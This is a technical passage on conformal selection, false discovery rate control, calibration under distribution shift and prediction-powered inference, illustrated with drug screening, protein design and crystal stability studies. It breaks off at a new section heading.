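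The theorem guarantees a false discovery rate of at most q for any model and any number of calibration items, provided that the calibration items are exchangeable with the candidates. The proof uses ranks, as the proof of the coverage theorem does, to show that a candidate has a probability of at most t of both being a failure and getting a p-value of t or less. This is weaker than the usual property of a p-value. If half of all items are failures, as many as 10 per cent of the failures can have a p-value of 0.05 or less, whereas the usual property would allow only 5 per cent. The weaker property is enough because a false lead must both be a failure and have a small p-value.

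The p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring failures, all the p-values are too small at once. Jin and Candès prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q under this kind of dependence, because each of the m candidates adds at most q/m.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) explains that different cut-offs on the same p-values control different errors. A cut-off at q limits only the chance of error for each candidate. With m candidates, a cut-off at q/m makes even one false lead unlikely, but it found almost no good candidates in Jin and Candès's simulations.

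They trained a small neural network on 60 per cent of the molecules in the HIV library, calibrated on another 20 per cent and selected candidates from the remaining 8,000 or so. The table gives averages over 100 random splits.

| Target | Observed false discovery rate | Share of active molecules found | Molecules selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
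| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

The false discovery rate was just below the target each time. Because the network was trained only briefly, the method missed active molecules, but its control of false discoveries remained valid. A chemist who wants to find more of them needs a better model or a higher tolerance for false leads.

### The size and quality of the calibration set

With 1,000 calibration items, the smallest p-value that the formula can give is 1/1,001. If there are 10,000 candidates and the target is 10 per cent, a list of k candidates qualifies only if 1/1,001 is at most 0.1k/10,000, so k must be at least 100. The shortest possible list therefore has 100 candidates, and every one of them must score higher than all the known failures. In general, a list needs at least

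$$k_{\min} = \frac{m}{q\,(n+1)}$$

candidates, rounded up. With 10,000 calibration items the minimum falls to 10. Discarding the low-scoring candidates first does not help, because the chemist must apply the same filter to the calibration set, which shrinks in proportion.

The minimum list size matters most when good candidates are rare. If only 30 of the 10,000 candidates are good, any list of 100 or more is at least 70 per cent false. To keep the average false share at 10 per cent, the method must return nothing in at least six of every seven such screens. Choi (2026) uses this argument in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* to bound the share of good candidates that any such method can find.

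Choi also examines calibration sets in which failures are too rare. Archives of past experiments often contain a higher proportion of successes than a new library does. If 20 per cent of the calibration items are failures but 80 per cent of the candidates are, each known failure stands for about four failures among the candidates instead of one. The false discovery rate can then approach 40 per cent when the target is 10 per cent. Choi corrects for this by computing the p-values from the known failures alone, replacing n with their number. The correction works if failures have the same distribution of scores in the calibration set and among the candidates, but it increases the minimum list length. With 200 known failures among the 1,000 calibration items, the minimum rises from 100 to 498 candidates.

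Errors in the calibration labels also distort the count. If an assay records an inactive compound as active, the count misses a failure and the p-values become too small, which lets in more false leads. The opposite error makes the p-values too large and the list of candidates too short. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) develops a method for such data and reports finding no earlier work on the problem.

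### Tests on drug-screening data

*Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 15 datasets that the drug company Merck had released for a prediction contest. Each dataset contains between 1,569 and 37,388 compounds. Together they cover potency against a target, unwanted activity against other targets, and properties such as how the body absorbs or breaks down a compound. Compounds counted as desirable if their values were below a cut-off, and between 6 and 57 per cent of compounds did, depending on the dataset.

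For each dataset, they trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on half the compounds, calibrated it on 35 per cent and selected from the remaining 15 per cent. They repeated this for 100 random splits, with targets from 10 to 50 per cent, on both the full datasets and random 10 per cent samples of them. They compared the results with two versions of eCounterscreen, an earlier method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and picks a cut-off that gave acceptable results on past data.

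Conformal selection kept the average share of false leads at or below the target on all 15 full datasets. eCounterscreen often exceeded the target, especially on small datasets and when the target was strict. Conformal selection found about as many desirable compounds as eCounterscreen, and clearly more on some datasets. It was also faster, taking 39 seconds on the largest dataset, compared with 71 seconds for one version of eCounterscreen and 22 hours for the other.

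These tests favoured the method in two ways. First, random splits make the calibration compounds and the candidates exchangeable, so the theorem applies automatically. Merck had also split each dataset by time, to imitate predicting later compounds, but Bai and colleagues used only the earlier part. Second, the calibration set was more than twice as large as the pool of candidates, so at a 10 per cent target the shortest list had about five compounds. In a real screen, the pool is usually much larger than the calibration set.

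Conformal selection sets the length of the list and leaves the model's ranking almost unchanged. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (Srivastava and Kassetty, 2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates could improve the ranking itself. The model predicted how readily 832 molecules dissolve in fat rather than water, and 22 per cent of the molecules counted as hits. Among the 124 molecules with the highest predictions, 61.5 per cent were hits. First removing the 20 per cent of molecules with the widest conformal intervals lowered this figure to 59.1 per cent, and ranking by the lower end of the interval gave only 44.4 per cent. Removing uncertain molecules gave no significant improvement in any of the 20 combinations of list length and number removed that the paper tested.

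In this study, the widest intervals mostly went to molecules whose nearest relatives in the training data differed a lot from one another. The study covers one type of model, and its ranking tests use one property, so uncertainty may help more with other models or properties. Srivastava and Kassetty also ran conformal selection with a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent. The observed rate was 30 per cent when the calibration molecules shared their core structures with the training set and the candidates did not. Kang and colleagues found a similar failure in materials screening when the calibration crystals came from a different pool.

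### The share of false leads in a single screen

The theorem bounds an average over many screens, but a laboratory may run only one. In the worked example with 999 calibration items and 1,000 candidates, an average of 5 failures have a p-value of 0.005 or less. In about 9 per cent of screens, 10 or more failures have p-values that low, and they would make up at least 20 per cent of a list of 50.

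*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the share of false leads in the list that a laboratory actually has. Under exchangeability, the ranks of the candidates among the calibration items follow the same distribution whatever the data and the model, so a computer can simulate them by ranking n + m random numbers. After many simulations, it finds a curve that stays above the simulated number of small p-values at every threshold in, for example, 90 per cent of the runs. Dividing the curve's value at the chosen threshold by the number of candidates selected gives the bound.

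A chemist who fixed the threshold of 0.005 in advance could be 90 per cent sure of having at most 9 false leads in a list of 50, or 18 per cent. A bound that holds at every threshold at once is somewhat looser, but it lets the chemist look at the results, try several list lengths and choose any of them without losing the guarantee. On a dataset of drug–protein binding strengths, the bounds of Song and colleagues stayed above the true share of false leads and were much closer to it than an earlier bound was.

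Ordinary conformal selection does not allow this freedom. A chemist who gets 3 candidates at a 5 per cent target and then tries 10 per cent has no guarantee for the second list. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, address this by replacing p-values with e-values, which measure evidence in a way that stays valid under such choices. Their method produces a series of lists, each with an estimate α̂ of its share of false leads. The user can pick whichever list suits the budget, for example the most reliable one with at least 50 candidates. Writing FDP for the actual share of false leads in the chosen list, they prove that

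$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

This guarantee limits the average ratio of the actual share of false leads to the estimated share, but it limits the average actual share only approximately. Suppose half of all screens report an estimate of 10 per cent and contain no false leads, while the other half report 40 per cent and contain 80 per cent. The ratios are 0 and 2, so their average is 1 and the guarantee holds, yet the average estimate is 25 per cent and the average actual share is 40 per cent. The approximation is good when the estimates vary little from screen to screen. The bound of Song and colleagues does not have this gap, although it can fail in a stated fraction of screens.

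### Near-duplicates and several requirements

A shortlist that meets its target for false leads may still waste money if it contains many variants of a few molecules, because similar compounds tend to work in the same way. Removing near-duplicates by hand can break the guarantee. Suppose a list of 50 has 45 active molecules from three families and 5 false leads that resemble nothing else on the list. Keeping one molecule from each family leaves 3 active molecules and 5 false leads, so the share of false leads rises from 10 to 62.5 per cent.

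In *Diversifying conformal selections*, Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) compute an e-value for each of m candidates and search for the most diverse list of k candidates whose e-values are all at least m/(qk), where q is the target false discovery rate. Any list that meets this condition keeps the false discovery rate at or below q, however the user chose it. Shorter lists need much stronger evidence for each candidate. With 1,000 candidates and a 10 per cent target, a list of 50 needs e-values of at least 200, while a list of 8 needs at least 1,250. The user decides how to measure diversity, for example by the similarity of molecular structures. The final list is always a subset of the one ordinary conformal selection would return at the same target, so a chemist who wants other molecules must accept a higher target. For large problems, they use a faster approximation that could raise the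 false discovery rate by a known factor, although they saw no increase in practice.

Many candidates must also satisfy more than one condition. Drug developers, for example, often want a molecule whose fat solubility lies between two cut-offs. A chemist might run conformal selection once for each cut-off and keep the molecules on both lists, but the combined list can have a higher proportion of false leads than either original list. Suppose each list has 100 molecules, including 10 false leads, and 40 molecules are on both. The false leads on the "above the lower cut-off" list are too low, so they are correct entries on the "below the upper cut-off" list. Likewise, the false leads on the second list are correct entries on the first. All 20 false leads could therefore be among the 40 shared molecules, so half of the combined list could be false leads.

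*Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a single p-value for the whole range, based on the number of known failures whose predictions lie at least as far inside the range as the candidate's. In simulations with a target of 30 per cent false leads, this method produced 28.7 per cent, while simpler combinations of conformal selection produced between 20.1 and 37.7 per cent. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (2025) extends the approach to several properties at once. In one of its tests, on drug data with 15 properties, about 21 per cent of the test compounds pass all 15 cut-offs.

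### Prediction sets for the selected candidates

A chemist may also want to know how good each selected molecule is likely to be, which requires a prediction set that remains reliable after selection. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with 30 images, each of a vehicle, an aircraft or a bird. Three of the conformal sets miss the true label, as expected for 90 per cent coverage. Nine others are useless because they contain all three labels, but dropping them leaves 3 errors among 21 sets, which raises the error rate from 10 to 14 per cent.

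*Confidence on the Focal* corrects for this by comparing each selected item only with calibration items that the same rule would have selected. In the example, this reduced the errors to 2 in 21, but 5 of the corrected sets again contained all three labels. Li and colleagues first build a set of at most two labels for every image, then use conformal p-values to choose which sets to report. This gave 21 usable sets with 2 errors. They prove that the expected share of reported sets that are wrong stays below the chosen level, under the same exchangeability assumption.

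## When new candidates differ from the calibration data

Discovery violates exchangeability by design, because labels exist for the compounds and proteins that earlier scientists chose to study, while the candidates have never been made. Often the model that scores the candidates also helped to propose them. If a noisy measurement made one protein variant look brighter than it is, a model trained on that measurement will propose similar variants and overestimate their brightness too.

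### Reweighting old labels

Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its label does not. Calculated crystal energies fit this description well, because a given structure has the same energy whoever proposes it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction to this case by giving each calibration case a weight,

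$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how common such an input is among the new candidates to how common it is in the calibration population. For a candidate x, the threshold is the smallest calibration score q̂ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le \hat q} w(X_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)\Big].$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

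In the earlier example, errors are spread evenly up to 20 meV for oxides and up to 80 meV for intermetallics, and each family makes up half of the calibration set. If only a tenth of the new candidates are oxides, the old interval of ± 64 meV still covers all the oxides and 80 per cent of the intermetallics, but its overall coverage falls to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82 per cent. Weighting each calibration error by its family's share of the new candidates divided by its share of the calibration set gives weights of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for oxides and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for intermetallics. This raises the threshold to 71 meV and restores 90 per cent coverage.

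The theorem guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α for any model, provided the weights are correct up to a constant factor. It also requires that every kind of candidate in the new pool could have appeared in the calibration set. If the calibration population contains no intermetallics, for example, no weighting can make up for their absence. Candidates of a kind that is rare in the calibration population get very wide intervals. With 99 calibration cases whose weights average 1, a candidate with a weight above 11 gets an infinite 90 per cent interval.

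Weighting also makes a calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which is 61 for 100 calibration crystals in the example. The true coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to the next.

Scientists rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without new labels by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration inputs from the new ones. If the classifier gives x a probability p̂ of being new, the weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from wing sections, after making certain inputs more common in the test data. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals covered 82.2 per cent of the shifted cases. Weighted intervals covered 90.8 per cent with the true weights and 91.0 per cent with estimated ones. This was an easy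 test, because the data had only five input variables and one of the two classifiers had exactly the right form for the shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) addresses the harder case where the relation between inputs and labels also changes.

### When the model designs the candidates

A protein engineer measures some variants, trains a model on them and then draws new sequences that the model rates highly. The distribution of the new sequences depends on the training labels, including their errors. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The relation between sequence and property stays fixed, but the new sequences violate the ordinary weighted method's requirement that they be independent of the training data.

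An engineer with plenty of labels can hold some out and use split conformal prediction. Once the model is fixed, its designs are independent of the calibration data, so the ordinary weights apply. With only a hundred labels, there are none to spare for calibration, so Fannjiang and colleagues reuse the training data. For each possible value y of the designed protein, and for each training protein i, they retrain the model with the designed protein (labelled y) in place of protein i. They then calculate the probability that the retrained procedure would have proposed protein i, and divide it by the probability of protein i in the original library to get its weight. The interval includes y if its score is not too high among the weighted scores. They prove coverage of at least 1 − α for any model and any number of measurements, under the same condition on the range of inputs.

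A naive implementation fits a separate model for every combination of i and y. Gaussian processes and ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients) require only n + 1 fits.

Protein engineers have an advantage here. They often know both distributions exactly, because they choose how to randomize the original library and which rule generates the designs. Fannjiang and colleagues drew sequences with probability proportional to exp(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is the predicted property and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high predictions. With λ = 6, a protein with predicted brightness 1.5 is about 400 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.5.

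They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness had already been measured, so the true value of every design was known. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 variants, designed one protein, and repeated this 2,000 times for each setting. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the intended 90 per cent and never exceeded 92.4 per cent. But with 96 training variants and λ of 4 or more, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the dataset.

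The intervals can also help set λ. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the lower end of the interval exceeded the brightness of a natural parent protein less and less often, so choosing λ from the predictions alone would have set it too high. In a second test, on the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy, up to λ = 4 almost no designs had infinite intervals, but at λ = 7 more than 17 per cent did.

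This theory covers one round of design, but in active learning a model repeatedly chooses which cases to label and retrains on them. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the analysis to several rounds. In materials screening the difficulty starts earlier, because substitution rules and generative models produce the candidates and nobody knows the calibration and candidate distributions exactly. The CrystalJev study by Kang and colleagues tested how well estimated weights work in this setting.

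### From an energy threshold to a probability

The study starts from Matbench Discovery, a benchmark of about 215,000 hypothetical crystals generated by swapping elements in five rounds. According to density-functional theory (DFT) calculations, 15.5 per cent of them lie on or below the convex hull, the lowest energy of any competing mixture of known compounds.

For each of 65 models, Kang and colleagues used the labels of a random 5 per cent of the crystals to fit a curve that gives the probability that a crystal is stable at each predicted distance from the hull. At a predicted distance of zero, the usual threshold, this probability is often well below one half. Most of the models are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. For the 25 potentials trained only on data derived from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated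 crystals, 19 to 46 per cent of the crystals predicted to lie within 5 meV per atom of the hull were stable, depending on the potential.

The cause lies partly in the candidates. There are 1.6 times as many crystals in the 25 meV above the hull as in the 25 meV below it, so errors carry more unstable crystals down across the threshold than stable ones up. If the density of crystals near the hull grows as exp(κE), and a model's errors there are normal with bias b and standard deviation s, then

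$$P(\text{stable} \mid \hat E = t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\kappa s^2 - t}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the fitted κ of 14.5 per electronvolt, an unbiased model with a typical error of 30 meV gives a crystal predicted exactly on the hull a 33 per cent chance of being stable. Across the 65 models, this formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the fitted probabilities.

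A probability also gives a decision rule. Suppose a stable crystal is worth 1 and each attempt to make one costs c. An attempt with success probability p gains p − c on average, so it is worthwhile when p ≥ c. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and c is 0.5, the laboratory should attempt the first two and expect 1.5 successes. With the unbiased model above, the rule accepts crystals predicted to lie up to 25 meV above the hull when c is 0.1, but only those predicted to lie at least 29 meV below it when c is 0.7.

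For each of the 25 potentials, a fixed threshold at zero is the best choice at only one cost per attempt, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.48. At a cost of 0.7, the calibrated rule was worth a median of 12.8 more hits per 1,000 candidates than the fixed threshold. In the median case, its predicted number of hits was within 0.3 per cent of the actual number. Labels for about 200 randomly chosen candidates were enough to fit a nearly optimal calibration curve.

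The usual accuracy score does not show some large differences between models. MACE-MP-0 scores higher than CHGNet on the benchmark (0.669 against 0.612), but only 86 per cent of its 1,000 most confident candidates were stable, compared with 99 per cent for CHGNet. At a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, conformal selection returned 1,317 candidates for MACE-MP-0 and 6,461 for CHGNet.

Calibrated probabilities also help to decide which candidates deserve more computation. Suppose that a check costing k would reveal whether a crystal is stable. For a candidate with p below c, checking first gains p(1 − c) − k instead of nothing. For one with p above c, it gains c(1 − p) − k more than attempting it at once. Checking therefore pays only if

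$$\frac{k}{1-c} < p < 1-\frac{k}{c}.$$

With c = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the laboratory should check candidates between 0.1 and 0.9, discard those below and attempt those above.

Similar reasoning applies to relaxation, in which a potential moves the atoms until the forces on them vanish. This takes about thirty times as much computation as a single evaluation. CrystalJev is a small classifier that estimates stability from a single evaluation of the unrelaxed crystal. When Kang and colleagues relaxed only the tenth of the candidates whose probabilities were closest to c, with c = 0.5, they kept about three-quarters of the benefit of relaxing all of them. Relaxing the most probable candidates first, as screening campaigns usually do, kept at most 4 per cent, because the laboratory would have attempted those anyway. The classifier, however, needed 10,000 to 30,000 labels to match recalibrated relaxations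 for the two older potentials, and it remained worse than relaxation for five newer ones.

### Calibrating on early rounds

All these results used calibration crystals drawn at random from the pool of candidates. A real campaign has labels for its earlier candidates and must decide on later ones. Kang and colleagues imitated this by calibrating conformal selection on rounds 1 and 2 of the benchmark and selecting from rounds 4 and 5, with a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The observed rate exceeded the target for 20 of the 25 potentials, mostly by a small margin. CHGNet reached 18 per cent, and the others stayed below 15. Of the 30 potentials trained on larger datasets, 29 stayed under the target, probably because their errors are smaller, though the training data for some of them included the benchmark's crystals.

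Kang and colleagues next compared remedies for the 25 potentials, using 20 random draws of calibration data and batches of 2,000 later crystals. This time they counted a potential as failing only if its average rate was significantly above the target.

| Calibration data | Potentials significantly above 10% | Median false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | 8 of 25 | 10% |
| Early rounds, reweighted | 15 of 25 | 12% |
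| 100 random labels from later rounds | 0 of 25 | 2% |
| 200 random labels from later rounds | 0 of 25 | 5% |
| 500 random labels from later rounds | 0 of 25 | 7% |

Reweighting made the results worse. The classifier that supplied the weights distinguished early from late crystals only moderately well (an AUROC of 0.74), so its weights added noise and removed little bias. Conformal selection is sensitive to such noise because the length of the list depends on a few high-scoring failures in the calibration set. The theorem for weighted selection assumes the true weights, and estimated weights are not guaranteed to be close to them.

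Calibrating on fresh labels restored control for every potential, but with small calibration sets the method selected fewer candidates. With 100, 200 and 500 labels from the later rounds, it found 9, 20 and 34 per cent of the stable crystals, compared with 48 per cent under the invalid calibration on early rounds. Adding 100 new labels to the old calibration set did not help, because the mixture was still not exchangeable with the candidates.

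### Labels that the model chose

Active learning produces its own labelled data, which researchers may want to use for calibration. Kang and colleagues simulated campaigns on 30,000 benchmark crystals, starting with labels for 500 chosen at random. In each of 20 rounds, they added labels for the 250 crystals the model rated highest and retrained it. These campaigns found 3.7 to 3.8 times as many stable crystals as random selection.

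When the researchers recalibrated the model's probabilities on the most recent choices, the model underestimated the number of stable crystals left in the pool by 76 to 80 per cent. If 1,000 remained, it would have forecast only 200 to 240, and a laboratory relying on that forecast could have stopped far too early. The recent choices were a poor calibration set because they came from the top of the ranking, unlike the remaining crystals, and because the model had just trained on them.

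Three other calibration sets reduced the error to between 13 and 25 per cent: the original random sample, a random tenth of each batch, and all the chosen crystals, with predictions from models that had not trained on them. None forecast the yield of the next batch without bias. Choosing a tenth of each batch at random is still a sensible precaution, since it uses only a tenth of the budget and supplies labels for crystals that the model did not select.

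### A test on 2,100 new calculations

Old benchmarks are poor tests of new discoveries because their crystals may have counterparts in the training data. By 2026, 99.4 per cent of the benchmark's crystals had a counterpart in Alexandria, a large database that supplied training data for several of the newest potentials. Kang and colleagues therefore generated 8,000 crystals by substituting elements into known structures. Of these new crystals, 83 per cent had no counterpart in Alexandria. They ran DFT calculations on 600 chosen at random, then on the 100 that the potential ORB-v3 ranked highest, and then on another 1,400 chosen at random.

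They fixed the forecasts, samples and main analyses before each set of calculations. But they published the digital fingerprints of their plans for these three sets only after they had the labels, so readers have to trust their account of the order.

Calculations finished for 1,984 of the random candidates, and 113 of these crystals, or 5.7 per cent, were stable. Eight potentials, calibrated on the old benchmark, had predicted between 131 and 157. They overstated the stable share by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval for the error excluded zero for all eight. Their ranking of the candidates remained much more reliable, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.97. The probabilities were still useful for some decisions. When an attempt cost 0.7, using them instead of the energy threshold gave 28 more net hits per 1,000 candidates for MACE-MP-0 and 21 more for CHGNet. For ORB-v3,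 the threshold on its relaxed energies did better than the probabilities at low costs.

The overstatement could have had two causes. The new crystals might be stable less often than the old benchmark suggested, or the new calculations might label the same crystal differently than the old ones did. The second was plausible because the new calculations used a later release of the files that describe each element's inner electrons. The researchers had corrected for this with a fixed energy shift per element, but the correction was approximate.

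To find out which it was, they used the new protocol to recalculate the 1,105 crystals in the old calibration data whose chemistry matched the new pool. They fixed the rule for interpreting the result beforehand, and this time they published the fingerprint before they had any of the labels. The calculations finished for 1,099 crystals. Among these, the share of stable crystals was only 0.4 percentage points higher under the old protocol than under the new one (95 per cent interval −0.6 to 1.4), and the forecasts were well calibrated against both sets of labels.

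The few disagreements between the two protocols could not explain the gap either. The new protocol labelled as stable 92 per cent of the crystals that were stable under the old one, and 1.5 per cent of the unstable ones. Among 1,000 crystals of which 50 are stable, it would therefore miss 4 and wrongly add about 14. Converted to the old protocol, the stable share of the new candidates fell from 5.7 to 5.2 per cent, and the overstatement grew to between 1.4 and 2.8 points. Under the rule fixed in advance, the gap therefore counted as a change in the population, not in the protocol.

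The size of the effect is uncertain because a calculation can settle into an arrangement of atoms that is not the most stable one, which makes a crystal look less stable than it is. When Kang and colleagues repeated the calculations for 461 crystals from other starting points, the stable share of the random candidates rose by 0.7 percentage points. That would leave an overstatement of 0.2 to 1.6 points, clearly above zero for three of the eight potentials. This correction is probably too large, because the old labels also came from single calculations and have the same problem.

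The researchers then used the first random sample to correct the forecasts for the second, in which 1,389 calculations finished. The table compares this correction with two that need no new labels. One uses the unlabelled candidates to re-estimate what share are stable, and the other reweights the old data.

| Forecast for the second sample | Error in the stable share, in points | Potentials whose interval includes zero |
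|---|---|---|
| Old calibration | +1.0 to +2.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Re-estimated stable share | −2.5 to −0.7 | 1 of 8 |
| Reweighted old data | +0.3 to +1.4 | 5 of 8 |
| 595 labels from the first sample | −0.9 to +0.8 | 8 of 8 |

In this experiment, the classifier distinguished old crystals from new ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.975. Few old crystals resembled the new ones, so the 10,774 crystals in the calibration set had an effective sample size of only about 545. Reweighting still removed part of the error, and a direct comparison found no significant difference, for any potential, between the error left after reweighting and the error left after using fresh labels. Fresh labels were more reliable across the two experiments, but this experiment alone does not show that they work better than reweighting.

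Of the 100 crystals on ORB-v3's shortlist, 98 were stable. ORB-v3 had predicted 99.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3 if the candidates are treated as independent. Both failures came from replacing antimony with tungsten in the same parent structure, and three other potentials had given each a probability of stability of at most 1 per cent. A second model can thus check a shortlist with little extra compute.

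The figure of 98 depends on which competing compounds count as known. When the researchers added the compounds in Alexandria to the comparison, only 52 of the 100 were still stable, and the stable share of the second random sample fell from 5.8 to 1.7 per cent. A forecast calibrated against the shorter list overstates stability against the longer one, even if its calibration sample closely matches the new pool.

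### Keeping a random sample of the new pool

The practical rule is to label a random sample of the new candidates and calibrate on it before choosing from the rest. The sample must come from the full pool, before the model ranks or filters it. Otherwise, every later candidate must pass through the same filter.

The main cost is that most of these labels will be failures. In the CrystalJev test, 595 random calculations found 32 stable crystals, while the 100 at the top of the ranking found 98. The size of the sample depends on its purpose:

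- Correcting the overall level of the forecasts took about 200 labels, which left a typical error of 0.6 to 1.2 points. With only 25 labels, a simple correction was usually worse than none. A cautious version, which moves the old forecast only as far as the evidence warrants, made matters worse in 20 to 42 per cent of trials instead of 58 to 83 per cent.
- A screen that discards at most 5 per cent of the stable candidates needs at least 19 stable crystals in its calibration set. If 5 per cent of the pool is stable, that takes about 400 labels.
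- A certified shortlist at a 10 per cent false discovery rate needs about 800 labels if it is to contain as few as 5 of 400 candidates.

Even a sample of several hundred gives only a weak guarantee for a particular screen. When calibrated on the 595 labels, a screen meant to keep 90 per cent of the stable crystals kept 88 to 95 per cent, compared with 74 to 85 per cent when calibrated on the old benchmark. However, for seven of the eight potentials, shortlists with a target of 20 per cent false leads contained 24 to 35 per cent. Random re-splits of the data gave rates at least as high 5 to 29 per cent of the time, so these results are within the normal variation between calibration sets. When Kang and colleagues required a guarantee for that particular calibration set, the method returned no candidates.

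Sometimes scientists cannot test a random sample of the new candidates, because each compound takes months to synthesize or because there is only one designed molecule to judge. If the designer knows the processes that produced both the old library and the new designs, exact weights on the calibration data can replace fresh labels. An infinite interval then means that the design has moved too far from the data. Otherwise, estimated weights are at best a rough check on how much the answer might change. The scientist can still use the model to rank candidates, but should state which population its probabilities came from.

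Calibration is hardest for predictions of synthesis. Kang and colleagues tested forecasts of calculated stability, and they expect a larger shift when the outcome is the result of a laboratory experiment. A campaign's successful and failed syntheses can also be used for calibration, but the model chose which ones to try, so calibrating on them alone risks the error seen in the simulated campaigns.

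## Estimating population quantities from predictions

In the crystal study, labels for 595 randomly chosen crystals corrected a forecast of how many crystals in a new pool were stable. Many scientific questions similarly ask for a share, an average or the strength of an association in a whole population. A researcher with a good model and a large unlabelled collection may be tempted to run the model on everything and analyse the predictions as if they were measurements.

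In the first section's example, a model with 91 per cent accuracy flags 27 per cent of residues, although only 20 per cent have the feature. The usual formula gives a very narrow interval around 27 per cent because it accounts only for random variation in which residues were collected, not for the model's mistakes.

### Correcting the average prediction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of gold-standard labels to measure the model's average error and then subtracts it. The scientist has n labelled items, with inputs X and true values Y, and N unlabelled items, with inputs X̃. N is usually much larger than n. The model f makes predictions for all of them, and the estimate of the population mean is

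$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

The second term is called the rectifier. In the residue example, the model wrongly flags 8 per cent of all residues and misses 1 per cent, so its average error is 7 points and the corrected estimate is 27 − 7 = 20 per cent. With a real labelled sample the measured error would differ somewhat from 7 points by chance, and the interval has to allow for this:

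$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}.$$

Here σ²(f−Y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²(f) is the variance of its predictions. The usual interval, which uses only the labels, is their average ± 1.96 × √(σ²(Y)/n), where σ²(Y) is the variance of the true values. Predictions therefore help if the errors vary less than the true values do.

Suppose a scientist has 500 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled items, and wants to know how common a yes-or-no property is. About half the items have it, so σ²(Y) is 0.25. The predictions have a variance of 0.20.

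| Method | Variance of the estimate | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.25/500 | 0.044 |
| PPI, error variance 0.05 | 0.05/500 + 0.20/50,000 | 0.020 |
| PPI, predictions uncorrelated with the truth | 0.45/500 + 0.20/50,000 | 0.059 |

With the accurate model, the 500 labels give an interval about as narrow as 2,400 labels would without predictions. In the last row, the errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.20 because the model's noise adds to that of the labels, so the interval is wider than the one from labels alone, but it is still valid. Treating the accurate model's predictions as measurements would give a half-width of only 0.004, which is too narrow unless the model's average error is almost zero.

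Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels. Even with unlimited unlabelled items, the interval's half-width would be about 0.020, so a narrower interval requires more labels or a better model.

The theorem guarantees that the interval's coverage is at least 95 per cent as n and N grow, even if the model outputs random numbers. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that hold for any sample size.

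### Quantiles and regression coefficients

The same correction works for other quantities. To find the median, the method tests each possible value θ by estimating the share of true values at or below it. Suppose 54 per cent of the unlabelled predictions are at most 5. Among the labelled items, 52 per cent of the predictions and 48 per cent of the true values are at most 5. The rectifier is −4 points, so the corrected share is 50 per cent and 5 is a plausible median. The confidence set contains every θ whose corrected share differs from 50 per cent by no more than chance would explain.

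For a linear regression, the method fits one regression to the predictions on the unlabelled items and another to the model's errors on the labelled items, then subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. If predicted house prices rise by 0.8 units for each unit of income, and the errors rise by 0.3, the corrected slope is 0.5. A model that overestimates every price by the same amount gives the right slope, because its errors do not change with income.

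Means, quantiles and regression coefficients all minimize some average loss, and at the minimum the average gradient g of that loss is zero. PPI estimates the average gradient from the predictions, corrects it with the labels, and keeps every θ for which

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_\theta\big(\tilde X_j, f(\tilde X_j)\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[g_\theta(X_i,Y_i)-g_\theta\big(X_i,f(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

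is close enough to zero. For the mean, the gradient is θ − y, which leads back to the first formula.

### Protein modifications in disordered regions

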